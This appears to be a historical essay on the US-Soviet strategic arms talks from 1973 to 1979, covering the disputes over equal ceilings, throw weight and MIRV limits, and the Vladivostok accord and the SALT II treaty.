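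The May instructions put more weight on a quick, provisional freeze on MIRVs for ICBMs. The United States would have kept some 350 Minuteman missiles with MIRVs, and the Soviet Union, which had not yet tested MIRVs, would have had none. Kissinger's staff regarded MIRVs as the most important thing to limit. To limit them, Kissinger was willing to consider leaving the Soviets ahead in delivery vehicles, so for him equivalence could come from an exchange of advantages. Elliot Richardson, secretary of defense for the first months of 1973, called such an exchange "asymmetrical parity" and warned that the two sides could not move from it to a more equal outcome later.

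The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave priority to equal totals. Their chairman, Admiral Thomas Moorer, wrote in May 1973 that equal totals, even at 2,500, were much more important than reaching an agreement that gave the Soviets more launchers. Clements agreed with the Chiefs and defined essential equivalence as equal totals plus equal rights to ICBMs and to the heaviest class of missile. The instructions would have let the Soviet Union keep 313 heavy missiles and the United States build none, so the Pentagon asked that each side have the right to 313. This right was largely formal, because Laird had already told Nixon that he preferred Soviet cuts to relying on building very large American missiles.

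In 1972 the Chiefs had judged that an SS-9 attack on the Minuteman force would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", which helps to explain their priorities. If they were right, throw weight was a less urgent problem than a treaty that openly gave the United States the lower total.

Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in July 1973, made throw weight the central measure of equality. "This is our theology," he told a Pentagon committee about essential equivalence, though he added that they need not be "meticulous" about matching throw weight. His staff's plan from that autumn shows how much inequality he would tolerate. Each side would have had 1,000 ICBMs with 3,000 warheads, but Soviet ICBMs would still have had 3 million pounds of throw weight against 1.7 million for the American ones. The Muskie paper likewise says that he did not ask for complete symmetry, but would not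 accept a balance in which every asymmetry favoured the Soviet Union.

Early in 1974 American officials worked on a narrower proposal, equal throw weight for missiles with MIRVs. The versions that the Pentagon and Kissinger's staff preferred limited ICBMs to 1.3 million pounds, exactly what the planned force of 550 Minuteman IIIs would carry. Schlesinger put the throw weight of the new Soviet SS-18 at eight times that of a Minuteman III, so a Soviet force made up only of SS-18s would have reached the limit with about 69 missiles. Equal throw weight could therefore allow very unequal numbers of missiles, this time in favour of the United States. The Soviets rejected the proposal at the mid-year summit.

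Harold Brown, secretary of defense under President Jimmy Carter, later gave a definition that did not depend on any single measure. His annual report for fiscal year 1979 set four conditions: the Soviet Union must not be able to turn its nuclear forces into political leverage or military advantage; the balance must remain stable, especially in a crisis; American advantages must offset Soviet ones; and American forces must neither be inferior nor look inferior. This definition is close to the "overall equality" that Muskie had proposed in 1972 and is open to the same objection from Jackson, since Brown did not say how much one advantage should count against another. His last condition also depends on opinion, so the United States could fail to meet it without any change in either side's weapons.

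### Arms balance and arms stability

In October 1974 Schlesinger told President Gerald Ford that the talks had two basic objectives, "arms balance and arms stability". He said the United States had to seek equal totals for balance, and needed control over throw weight and yields as well as numbers for stability. Balance here means how the two forces compare as they stand, while stability depends on what each could do to the other and is high when neither side would gain by striking first.

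Balance and stability can exist without each other. Nitze imagined both countries scrapping their ICBMs and building thousands of new ones, each with a throw weight of no more than 200 pounds. No missile that small could destroy more than one silo, and since some would always fail, an attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed. This would be fairly stable even if one side had somewhat more missiles than the other. But two equal forces of silo-based missiles with accurate MIRVs are unstable, because whichever side fires first gains an advantage.

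For the same reason, equal reductions do not necessarily help. If each side has L silo missiles with w accurate warheads apiece, an attacker has w × L warheads to aim at L silos, or w warheads per silo. Halving both forces leaves that ratio unchanged. Kissinger made this point in March 1973, when he said that the key to instability was the number of accurate MIRVs on each launcher. That September, a joint panel from the Pentagon and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency treated equal totals as a political option that would not ensure the survival of ICBMs.

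Schlesinger believed that the 1972 agreements achieved both objectives. He accepted that uncounted American advantages had offset the Soviet lead in missiles, and neither side yet had the mix of accuracy and payload needed to destroy the other's silos. He expected the United States to be behind by 1985, both in appearance and in real capability.

Officials disagreed about which objective should come first. Nitze thought stability in a crisis mattered most, because it bore directly on deterrence. Richardson put equivalence first, drawing on the political scientist Samuel Huntington's argument that Americans would not tolerate inferiority for long. He thought the risk of war would be greatest if the Soviets gained clear superiority and the United States then tried to catch up. By this reasoning, equivalence itself creates stability by removing the reason for a dangerous race.

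Kissinger and William Colby, Schlesinger's successor at the CIA, objected more directly that even if the Soviets destroyed nearly all the Minuteman missiles, American submarines and bombers would survive and the threat of retaliation would remain credible. Schlesinger did not really dispute this. He wanted to protect Minuteman because it could strike a few selected military targets quickly, giving a president an alternative to surrendering or destroying Soviet cities. His case for throw-weight limits is strong if the United States needed that option. If deterrence requires only assured destruction, losing Minuteman would be serious but would not give the Soviets a sensible reason to attack.

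Strategic stability, like balance, was not a neutral standard. Cameron (2025) finds in *Negotiating Primacy* that the United States and the Soviet Union both used it to justify their aims in the arms reduction talks of the 1980s but disagreed about what it required. In his account, the United States used the concept to tip the nuclear balance in its favour.

### "Equality and equal security"

The Soviet government had its own formula, "equality and equal security", which equal numbers with the United States would not satisfy. The Soviet Union also faced the British and French submarines that Semenov had cited in 1972, China's nuclear forces, and American "forward-based systems", meaning nuclear aircraft and missiles stationed within reach of Soviet territory. It had no comparable forces around the United States. In the Soviet view, a fair treaty would either limit these other forces or allow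 the Soviet Union more weapons to make up for them.

Some of this language appeared in the basic principles for SALT II that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in June 1973, which referred to each side's "equal security interests". Both governments could sign the phrase because neither had to accept the other's interpretation of it. CVCE (2003), an online archive of European history, has the transcript of a briefing at which Kissinger explained the principles to reporters one by one. Three months later he instructed the American delegation to describe its position as "fully consistent" with the principles.

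The two sides disagreed about what made a weapon strategic. The Soviets counted any American or Soviet weapon that could reach the other country's territory, a rule that left out their own medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The United States wanted to count only weapons of intercontinental range. It replied that its forward-based systems were there to defend allies against those missiles and Soviet aircraft, so a treaty that limited only the American systems would leave the allies exposed.

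Richardson told the council in March 1973 that the Soviets had opened SALT II by demanding that the United States withdraw all its forward-based systems, dismantle those systems' bases, bring home its forward-based submarines and take nuclear weapons off its bombers. They also wanted to make the unequal limits of 1972 permanent. Richardson thought the American opening position far more reasonable, though it would have required the Soviets to give up their lead in ICBMs and throw weight before any discussion of American forces in Europe.

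American officials considered four responses before the talks began, according to the OSD Historical Office. The first was to refuse to discuss forward-based systems until the two sides had settled the limits on central systems. The second was to promise not to build up forward-based forces in a way that undermined a treaty. The third was to offer token measures, and the fourth was to demand that the treaty also cover Soviet weapons able to strike American forces and bases abroad. Kissinger disliked the fourth because it would concede that SALT should cover "fringe systems". The United States adopted the first option in its instructions of November 1972, and in those of May 1973 it added that it was willing to consider measures against circumvention.

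A promise of that kind answered part of the Soviet complaint. In minutes from the first round of talks, available from the CIA, one American official admits that the Soviet point "is not a frivolous one" and asks what would happen if the United States sent 200 F-111 bombers to Europe. David Packard, then deputy secretary of defense, was willing to hold the number of aircraft steady but wanted to keep the right to replace older F-4s with F-111s. This arrangement would have limited how many aircraft faced the Soviets but not how capable those aircraft were.

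The claim about British, French and Chinese forces was harder to settle, because no single pair of ceilings could satisfy both governments. A Soviet force large enough to match all its rivals together would be superior to each of them separately, including the United States, while a force that matched only the United States would be weaker than the Soviet Union's possible enemies combined. Schlesinger saw an easier way to deal with China. He said in 1973 that the United States would not object if the Soviets built more intermediate-range missiles aimed at China, and would weep only "crocodile tears". Such missiles could not reach the United States, so under the American definition Moscow could have as many as it liked without asking for a higher intercontinental limit.

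*Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, an article in *Daedalus*, lists these claims among the issues the two governments resolved in reaching the Vladivostok agreement of November 1974, which set equal totals and gave the Soviets no formal compensation. The governments settled the issue diplomatically, and the aircraft stayed where they were. According to the OSD Historical Office, Kissinger told Ford's National Security Council on 2 December that these forces might count for little in retaliation but would hurt the Soviets badly if the United States struck first. Schlesinger interrupted to say he hoped nobody would hear that argument in public.

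## Vladivostok, 1974: equal ceilings chosen over balanced inequalities

By the time Gerald Ford became president in August 1974, the argument over how to measure equality had become a choice between two kinds of treaty. The Pentagon wanted equal aggregates, meaning the same ceiling for both countries on the combined number of ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers. Kissinger, by then secretary of state as well as national security adviser, was exploring offsetting asymmetries, a bargain that would allow the Soviet Union more delivery vehicles and the United States more missiles with MIRVs.

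According to the Department of Defense's history of the talks, Schlesinger's staff suspected Kissinger of caring more about reaching an agreement than about its terms. Schlesinger told them they were negotiating with Kissinger's staff as well as with the Russians.

### The offer of June 1974

Nixon had already proposed an unequal bargain to Moscow. In March 1974 Brezhnev suggested extending the Interim Agreement to 1980, and the Americans refused because an extension would have limited the number of Trident submarine missiles without restraining Soviet programmes. In June Nixon offered a shorter extension, under which the Soviets could keep their larger number of missile launchers through 1979 if they accepted a limit of 700 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, while the United States was allowed 1,100.

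The Soviets turned this down. They would accept 1,100 for the United States but wanted 1,000 for themselves. American officials all rejected that version because the United States would have had to stop its programme at once while the Soviets caught up, as Kissinger recalled in minutes of 7 October from the U.S. Department of State.

At the same meeting, officials disagreed about why Moscow had refused 700. Kissinger thought the Soviets must be planning more than that, or they "would have been crazy to turn it down". But Carl Duckett of the CIA had firm evidence of only 610 missiles that would get MIRVs. Schlesinger suggested that the Soviets, like the Americans, might have worried about how a lower number would look. Duckett's figure lends this some support, as does Brezhnev's statement in March that the Soviets would not test MIRVs on submarine missiles until the late 1970s. A limit of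 700 that lasted only through 1979 might not have forced them to give up many missiles, but it would have put the Soviet Union openly behind in the most modern kind of weapon.

### Four designs for a treaty

Kissinger (1974), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, set out four options for Ford before a meeting on 18 October.

Under equal aggregates, both sides would start at 2,500 delivery vehicles and come down to 2,000 by 1985, with no limits on MIRVs or throw weight. Kissinger called this more or less the Joint Chiefs' option, according to the Ford Presidential Library's *Minutes, National Security Council Meeting* (1974). The equal ceiling would have cut Soviet plans much more than American ones. The Soviets would have had to give up about 600 of the 2,600 delivery vehicles that American analysts expected them to have. The United States would have lost 54 old Titan ICBMs and 250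 old B-52s, which it already planned to retire. Schlesinger's office had earlier favoured a lower common ceiling of 1,700, which would have made the Soviets give up their new heavy missile, the SS-18.

Under this option, the Soviets could still have put MIRVs on 1,800 missiles, as many as the analysts expected without any treaty. Kissinger wrote that the option "could hardly be called arms control".

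A stricter option also limited each country's throw weight to 6 million pounds for all its missiles and 4 million for those with MIRVs. American missiles carried about 4.5 million pounds in total, so the overall cap would have had essentially no effect on them. The Soviets would have had to rebuild their force around smaller missiles. Kissinger put the chances of negotiating this at "close to zero".

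Kissinger's "compensating asymmetries" option allowed the United States 2,000 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union 2,200 by 1985. In return, the United States could have 1,300 missiles with MIRVs and the Soviet Union 1,050, none of them heavy missiles. The extra 200 Soviet missiles would be older ones without MIRVs. Kissinger argued that the United States would choose a smaller force of better weapons even without a treaty, so anyone who objected to the lower total was rejecting in an agreement what the country would do anyway.

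Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had suggested offering both countries the same choice of limits, an approach he called "equal rights unequally exercised". Each could choose either 2,000 delivery vehicles with 1,300 MIRVed missiles, or 2,200 with 1,050. American officials had little doubt that the United States would choose more MIRVs and the Soviet Union the higher total, so the two forces would look much as they would under compensating asymmetries. The proposal would have fitted the wording of the Jackson Amendment, since the United States would have had the same right to 2,200 delivery vehicles as the Soviet Union. Kissinger thought it might also avoid some squabbling about perceptions, but he suspected that the Americans would have to tell the Soviets plainly which numbers they wanted for each side.

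### Two hundred launchers or three hundred MIRVs

Ford had heard the main arguments on 7 October. Schlesinger told him that an unequal treaty would have little support in Congress and would violate the Jackson Amendment, which he said "requires equal numbers". The amendment had only asked for equal numbers, but Schlesinger was probably right about how senators would judge a treaty. Like Jackson, he expected the American lead in technology to fade, and he added that the United States could now match the Soviet total with new weapons it had on the way.

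Ford asked what use such a right would be if Congress, which had just cut $4.7 billion from his defence budget, would not pay for the weapons. Schlesinger answered that the treaty would run for eleven years and should not bind a future government to an unequal position. He also said the United States could reach 2,600 delivery vehicles for about a billion dollars a year by keeping its old B-52s and Polaris submarines while adding new B-1s and Tridents.

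They then argued about the exchange, which they rounded to 300 more MIRVed missiles for the United States against 200 more launchers for the Soviet Union. Schlesinger said that once a country had 600 or 700 MIRVed missiles, another 300 added little. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed and admitted that the United States already had more MIRV capacity than it needed. Kissinger replied that if 300 MIRVed missiles were not much help, 200 extra launchers could not do much harm.

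Schlesinger answered that launchers affected both perceptions and the number of targets an attacker had to hit. The point about targets has some merit, because an attacker must use warheads on every silo, even one holding an old missile. Otherwise he was judging launchers by how they looked, although he judged MIRVs by their military value. He thought the "average fellow on the Hill" would say the United States had accepted an unequal treaty. Ford was confident that he could win that argument in public, and told Schlesinger, "You take 2,000 launchers and I'll take more MIRVs."

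How high to set the equal ceiling got less attention. Schlesinger preferred 2,000 or 2,200 but considered the number secondary once the Soviets had accepted the principle of equality. Kissinger thought the Soviets might agree to 2,500 each within a year, and perhaps to 2,200 or 2,300. He thought getting close to 2,000 would require a confrontation and the threat of a massive American buildup. He also warned that if the ceiling were high, the administration would have to defend an arms agreement that required the United States to add weapons. Iklé disliked any agreement that merely ratified what both sides already planned, because he thought it would reward the Soviet military.

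### Brezhnev's offer and Kissinger's advice

In Geneva the Soviets were still asking for larger forces as compensation. They also proposed that the same proportion of each side's missiles should have MIRVs. This seemingly equal rule would have allowed the country with more missiles to have more MIRVs too.

Kissinger met Brezhnev in Moscow on October 25. The transcript is filed with *Memorandum for the President* (1974) by Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy. In it, Brezhnev now explained the unequal limits of 1972 by saying that the United States had deliberately allowed the Soviets "a certain apparent outward advantage" in submarines because it already had MIRVs. He was describing an offsetting bargain much like the one on Kissinger's list.

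During the visit Brezhnev offered a ten-year agreement with 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. (Both sides often said "launchers" when they were counting bombers too.) He justified the difference as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. Kissinger told Ford that the offer caused no military difficulty, because the planned American force was smaller than 2,200:

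| Planned US force, as Kissinger gave it to Ford | Number |
|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,000 |
| Poseidon submarine missiles | 496 |
| Trident submarine missiles | 240 |
| B-1 bombers | 240 |
| Total | 1,976 |

To use its full allowance, the United States would have had to keep obsolete weapons or buy more new ones, and Kissinger considered both expensive and unnecessary. He also thought the Soviets could not turn their extra 200 launchers into a meaningful advantage. But he advised pressing Brezhnev for equal numbers because of the "adverse political reaction" Ford might suffer.

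A week before the trip, in his notes for the meeting of 18 October, he had been more hopeful about public opinion. He did not believe that Congress, the public or America's allies had "such a simplistic view of the strategic balance" that they would look only at totals. He was defending a bargain that paired an unequal total with an American lead in MIRVs, which was easier to explain than Brezhnev's offer. At Vladivostok he said that domestic politics ruled out that bargain too.

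Brezhnev was willing to write a limit of 2,400 for both countries into the treaty if the United States promised not to exceed 2,200. Ford would have made that promise in a separate letter, so the public would have seen equal limits while the United States was bound to a lower one.

### Staggering the ceilings

The Americans instead offered Brezhnev the difference he wanted, but only for a fixed time. Through 1983, their counterproposal, which Kissinger handed to Ambassador Dobrynin on 13 November, would have limited the United States to 2,200 delivery vehicles and, in exchange, the Soviets to 1,120 missiles with MIRVs. In 1984 and 1985, each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, including 1,320 MIRVed missiles. Both would also accept sublimits on particular weapons: 250 new bombers, 288 missiles on Trident-type submarines and 180 new heavy ICBMs.

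Kissinger described this to Brezhnev as two agreements. The Soviet Union would be ahead in launchers and the United States in MIRVs until the end of 1983, and after that the two countries would be equal in both. The United States would give up nothing by waiting, since it did not plan to have even 2,200 launchers by then. Ford could tell Congress that the treaty ended in equality.

But reaching 2,400 would have been awkward. Brezhnev asked how the United States could get there by 1985 without building new silos, and Kissinger said it would slightly delay the Trident and the B-1. If these new weapons arrived earlier, the United States would have to retire old B-52s and Polaris submarines to stay under 2,200, and it would need those old weapons later to reach 2,400. It would have slowed its best programmes to reach a number for which it had no military use.

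### The evening of 23 November

Ford and Brezhnev met at a sanatorium near Vladivostok, where they and their advisers discussed the numbers until after midnight. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the discussion almost line by line. Brezhnev complained that the American position had stiffened since October and asked again for the letter about the last 200. Kissinger said the letter would be extremely dangerous in the political climate of the time and might not bind the next president, especially if Congress didn't know about it.

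Brezhnev then asked about setting unequal limits on both launchers and MIRVs for the whole ten years. Kissinger said that "from the strategic standpoint of the United States I would personally prefer it" and that he had suggested the same thing to Ford. He said the last 200 American weapons would not be very good, but such an arrangement was impossible at home. Ford agreed with Kissinger on the substance. He told Brezhnev that opponents could use an unequal treaty against him and détente, and that the next election might bring in an administration less committed to détente.

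The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected that the Americans were being one-sided. He said Soviet leaders would also have to answer questions about American bases in Europe, British and French nuclear weapons, and American submarines in European ports. Ford said he understood the argument and offered to give up the American submarine base at Rota, Spain, in 1984.

A little later Brezhnev left the room. When he came back, he proposed 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side, available from 1977 without any letter or waiting period. He said both governments could easily explain this to their people. Kissinger asked whether there would be other restrictions. "None," Brezhnev said, though he still wanted the ban on new silos.

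The Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control* includes a passage from Ford's memoirs in which Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs urge Ford to hold out for equality but expect that he will have to compromise. Kissinger tells Ford, in effect, to "hang tough" because the Soviets will come around. They did, but Kissinger looks less firm in the transcript. He had brought a compromise with him, and he told Brezhnev that he would have preferred an unequal deal.

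Brezhnev didn't explain his change of mind, but full equality had advantages for him. It removed the limit of 1,120 MIRVed missiles that would have applied to the Soviets until 1984. It also removed the sublimit of 180 heavy missiles with MIRVs. When Kissinger asked whether that sublimit still applied, Gromyko told him it had been part of the arrangement that gave the Soviets 200 more launchers. Since they were giving up the 200, the sublimit no longer applied.

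Ford called this a great concession and asked in return that each bomber count as one delivery vehicle, whatever it carried. Under the final terms, he got this only for bombers carrying bombs or short-range missiles. Every air-to-surface missile with a range of more than 600 kilometres counted separately, and this rule soon led to a quarrel over cruise missiles.

### The terms

The two leaders settled the framework on 24 November, and the governments agreed a written version on 10 December. According to the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, the new treaty would run from October 1977 to the end of 1985 and contain these limits:

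- Each side could have up to 2,400 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers in total.
- Up to 1,320 of its ICBMs and SLBMs could carry MIRVs.
- Each side could divide these totals as it wished, but neither could build new launchers for land-based ICBMs.
- The two sides would begin talks on further limits and possible reductions no later than 1980–81.

The Vladivostok agreement did not limit throw weight or count forward-based systems. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal, who worked on SALT for Kissinger, saw confirmation in the Soviet draft that the Soviets had given up on counting forward-based systems. They had previously written "strategic bombers", which might have covered American aircraft in Europe, and now wrote "heavy bombers". The new wording also helped the Americans argue that the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, should count, which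 became another dispute.

The Soviets kept their formula of "equality and equal security" in the text. They also had Ford's promise about Rota, which Brezhnev said he would be happy to report to his colleagues. So they got some compensation for forward-based systems, but outside the accord and without any extra weapons.

### What equality cost

The limits that the Americans considered in October and November show what changed when both leaders settled on equal numbers.

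| | Delivery vehicles, US / Soviet | MIRVed missiles, US / Soviet | Heavy missiles with MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal aggregates, by 1985 | 2,000 / 2,000 | no limit | up to 300 each |
| Compensating asymmetries, by 1985 | 2,000 / 2,200 | 1,300 / 1,050 | none |
| Staggered proposal, through 1983 | 2,200 / 2,400 | 1,320 / 1,120 | up to 180 each |
| Vladivostok accord | 2,400 / 2,400 | 1,320 / 1,320 | no separate limit |

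The accord allowed the Soviet Union 200 more delivery vehicles and 270 more MIRVed missiles than the unequal design Kissinger had defended in October. It also let the Soviets put MIRVs on their heavy missiles, the weapons that most worried the Pentagon. In return, the United States could have 400 more delivery vehicles, which it did not plan to build, and 20 more MIRVed missiles. The unequal design was better for the United States by any military measure.

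But the Soviets had never agreed to that design, and according to Kissinger's own paper, a ban on MIRVs for heavy missiles could be difficult to negotiate. The Soviets had refused 700 MIRVed missiles in June and might have refused 1,050. It is fairer to compare the accord with what Brezhnev asked about at Vladivostok, a difference in both launchers and MIRVs for the full ten years, though he gave no figures. If the first stage of the American proposal had continued through 1985, the Soviets would have had the same 2,400 delivery vehicles as under the accord but 200 fewer MIRVed missiles, and no more than 180 of their MIRVed missiles could have been heavy.

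The sublimit would have mattered because the Soviets were allowed 313 modern heavy missiles, and it would have let them put MIRVs on only 180. They could have kept the other 133 without MIRVs. Kissinger put the throw weight of an SS-18 at about 14,000 pounds, less than Schlesinger's estimate. Even on Kissinger's figure, those 133 missiles could carry nearly 1.9 million pounds, almost as much as the whole American ICBM force in 1973.

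Equality also pushed the common ceiling up. The Pentagon had wanted equal totals partly to force Soviet cuts, and had preferred a ceiling of 1,700 and then 2,000. The ceiling of 2,400 required the Soviets to give up only 100 to 200 of the delivery vehicles American officials expected them to have, and it left the United States room for 424 more than it planned. Even counting some 250 old bombers and missiles it wanted to retire, the American force in October 1974 was only about 2,150.

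The limit on MIRVs was just as easy for the United States to meet, since it planned nearly 1,300. How much the limit restrained the Soviets depended on which American estimate was right. Kissinger's paper for 18 October projected 1,800 Soviet MIRVed missiles without a treaty, but eleven days earlier he had spoken of a programme of about 1,000. The numbers Brezhnev proposed that evening did little to change the situation he had described to Ford on the train to the sanatorium. He had said off the record that their governments had "not achieved any real limitation" and were spurring the arms race on, according to the Ford Presidential Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974).

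### What equality gained

The main diplomatic gain was that the Soviets stopped asking for extra weapons as compensation. As late as October, Schlesinger had told Ford that they opposed equal totals in principle. Gromyko called giving up the 200 launchers "an enormous concession". The Soviets kept their 2,400, and the United States had no plans to match them, but the Soviets had accepted that equal totals could be fair even with British, French and forward-based weapons left out.

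When the National Security Council reviewed the accord on 2 December, Ford said its levels were below every intelligence estimate of what the Soviets would build without an agreement, and Schlesinger, his secretary of defense, backed him. Schlesinger had told Ford in October that he would not give up equal totals for a lead in MIRVs. He would therefore probably have opposed the bargain Kissinger preferred and made it harder to get through the Senate.

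Schlesinger supported the accord even though it did not limit throw weight, which he had treated for a year as the central issue. He told the council that a limit would have been better for both sides, but that the accord "does not permit them to outclass us" because the United States could build the Trident, the B-1 and a large new ICBM called the M-X if it needed more throw weight. In October he had wanted the treaty to reduce the Soviet advantage, but by December he was satisfied that the United States had the right to build up to it.

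## SALT II: what the equal ceilings left unequal

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, four and a half years after the Vladivostok accord. Every numerical limit in it was the same for both countries, as Congress had asked in 1972, but senators spent that summer arguing about whether the treaty was equal.

### Ceilings within ceilings

The treaty, as reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, set four limits, each covering a subset of the weapons counted under the previous one.

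| Limit for each country | What counted toward it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 during 1981 | ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft (neither country had any) |
| 1,320 | Launchers of missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles |
| 1,200 | Launchers of missiles with MIRVs |
| 820 | Launchers of ICBMs with MIRVs |

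Within these limits each country could choose its own mix. A country that filled all of them might have 820 ICBMs with MIRVs, 380 submarine missiles with MIRVs and 120 bombers with cruise missiles, leaving 930 places for missiles with single warheads and ordinary bombers. It could replace some of those ICBMs with more submarine missiles, but not the reverse. The two countries also could not build new fixed ICBM launchers, so the freedom to mix favoured submarines and bombers over silos.

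Satellites could not detect how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators counted by type. If either country had ever tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even one that carried a single warhead. Once a type of launcher had fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted as MIRV launchers, apart from those used only for tests and training. The Soviet Union also agreed to count every ICBM launcher around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Ukraine, as a MIRV launcher, whatever was in it.

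The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM at the most tested on that type by 1 May 1979. The limit was ten for the Soviet SS-18, six for the SS-19 and four for the SS-17. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven, but the United States had never deployed it with more than three and promised not to. New submarine missiles could carry up to fourteen.

The negotiators made exceptions even in the basic count, leaving out 177 abandoned American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles. They also left out 31 Soviet Bison bombers used as tankers, on condition that the Soviet Union altered them so that a satellite could tell they were not bombers.

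### Two forces under one ceiling

During the first round of talks, the United States relied on its own estimates of Soviet forces. In 1979 both governments declared their numbers in statements that the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces. The last three rows below are sums from those statements.

| Declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
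| of which for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of which for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| All delivery vehicles | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| All launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 1,046 | 752 |
| Delivery vehicles to remove to reach 2,250 | 33 | 254 |

The Soviet Union therefore had to give up about a tenth of its delivery vehicles and the United States a little over one per cent. The real difference was larger, because the treaty counted weapons in storage and the United States had about 2,150 deployed, according to Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*. The United States could probably have met the limit by scrapping 33 old bombers that no longer flew, and then put about 100 more weapons into service. Some of the weapons the Soviet Union gave up would also have been ageing bombers and missiles.

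The two forces would still have looked very different with 2,250 delivery vehicles each. A quarter of American delivery vehicles were bombers, compared with six per cent of Soviet ones. Four-fifths of the Soviet missiles with MIRVs were in silos, while nearly half of the American ones were on submarines. Neither country had to remove any missiles with MIRVs to meet the limit of 1,200, and the United States could add 154 and the Soviet Union 448.

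### Heavy missiles and throw weight

The treaty defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch weight or throw weight than the SS-19, the largest light missile. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for heavy missiles, which it was filling with the SS-18; earlier American papers had put the number at 313. The treaty barred both countries from building new ICBM silos, converting silos for light or old missiles into silos for modern heavy ones, or putting heavy missiles on mobile launchers. It did not mention the number 308 or single out the United States, but because the United States had no modern heavy launchers, these rules prevented it from having any.

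Kissinger had put the payload of each SS-18 at 14,000 pounds. By that figure, 308 SS-18s could carry about 4.3 million pounds, while the whole American ICBM force had carried about 2 million in 1973. With ten warheads each, the SS-18s could deliver 3,080 warheads, or nearly three for every American silo. The United States had 1,650 warheads on its Minuteman IIIs, little more than one for each of the 1,398 Soviet silos.

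*Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, an attack on Carter's secretary of defense from the website of the conservative campaigner and treaty opponent Phyllis Schlafly, carried this arithmetic further. It subtracted the 308 heavy missiles from the limit of 820, which left room for 512 other Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs. If all of those were SS-19s with six warheads, the Soviet Union's MIRVed ICBMs would have carried 6,152 warheads. But the treaty also let each country build one new type of light ICBM with up to ten warheads, and the United States was developing such a missile, the MX (the M-X of 1974). In principle, either country could have had 820 ICBMs with ten warheads each, so the legal limits were equal here too. But the Soviet Union already had its big missiles, while the United States would have had to pay for its own.

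Carter had tried to reduce the Soviet lead directly. In March 1977 his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, described a new proposal to the Soviet ambassador before taking it to Moscow. Dobrynin (1977), in *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance*, recorded these terms:

- Each side would come down to 2,000 delivery vehicles and 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs.
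- The Soviet Union would keep perhaps 150 heavy missiles instead of 300.
- Both sides would stop deploying new types of ICBM and would limit missile tests.
- Both would ban mobile ICBMs, and the United States would give up the MX.
- Both would ban cruise missiles with a range of more than 2,500 kilometres.
- The United States would stop claiming that the Backfire was an intercontinental bomber.

This bargain kept the totals equal while trading one concession for another. Halving the Soviet heavy missile force would have left it with about 1,500 warheads, too few to aim two at every American silo, though SS-19s could have made up some of the difference. In return, the Soviet Union would not have faced a new American missile that threatened its own silos. Vance told Dobrynin that, looking to the future, this was sufficient compensation.

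Dobrynin asked what the Soviet Union would get in return. Vance said that a ceiling of 2,000 would also affect the United States, which had 2,150 delivery vehicles, but he conceded that the Soviet Union would lose more. Moscow would have had to dismantle about 150 modern missiles and several hundred other weapons, while the main American concession was giving up a missile that did not yet exist. The proposal would have made both sides' silos safer, but the Soviets had good reason to call it uneven.

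Vance also offered a simpler alternative, signing the Vladivostok terms and leaving cruise missiles and the Backfire for later talks. The Soviets refused both proposals. Vance told reporters that Brezhnev had called the larger one "one-sided and unfair", according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. Carter (1977), in *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, told the public about the plan the same week, and Gromyko later complained that Washington had rushed out a one-sided account of the talks. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the Soviets also refused because Brezhnev had staked his prestige on Vladivostok and Soviet leaders saw deep cuts as a repudiation of it.

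When Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva that May, Gromyko still accused the Americans of trying to change "the balance of interests" that the two sides had found at Vladivostok. But according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, they agreed on a treaty lasting until 1985 and a shorter protocol for some of the hardest questions. Carter eventually got the limit of 1,200 missiles with MIRVs that he had asked for and a little over a third of the cut he had asked for in delivery vehicles, but no cut in heavy missiles.

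The Soviet Union gained most from this outcome, though it accepted some restraints on how it could use its throw weight. Schlesinger had once estimated that an SS-9 could carry 20 small warheads with American technology, and the treaty limited its replacement, the SS-18, to ten. Neither side could build a missile bigger than the SS-18 or enlarge a silo by more than 32 per cent. Christman, an army officer who had served on the National Security Council staff and supported the treaty, rightly calls these limits on throw weight indirect in *The Selling of SALT*, since the treaty did not cap the total. The United States kept the MX, which Vance had offered to give up.

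An equal American right to heavy missiles, which the Pentagon had wanted in 1973, would have made the treaty look fairer but would not have removed any of the SS-18 warheads aimed at Minuteman. The critics' complaint about unequal rights was therefore weaker than their complaint about the Soviet missiles themselves.

### The Backfire

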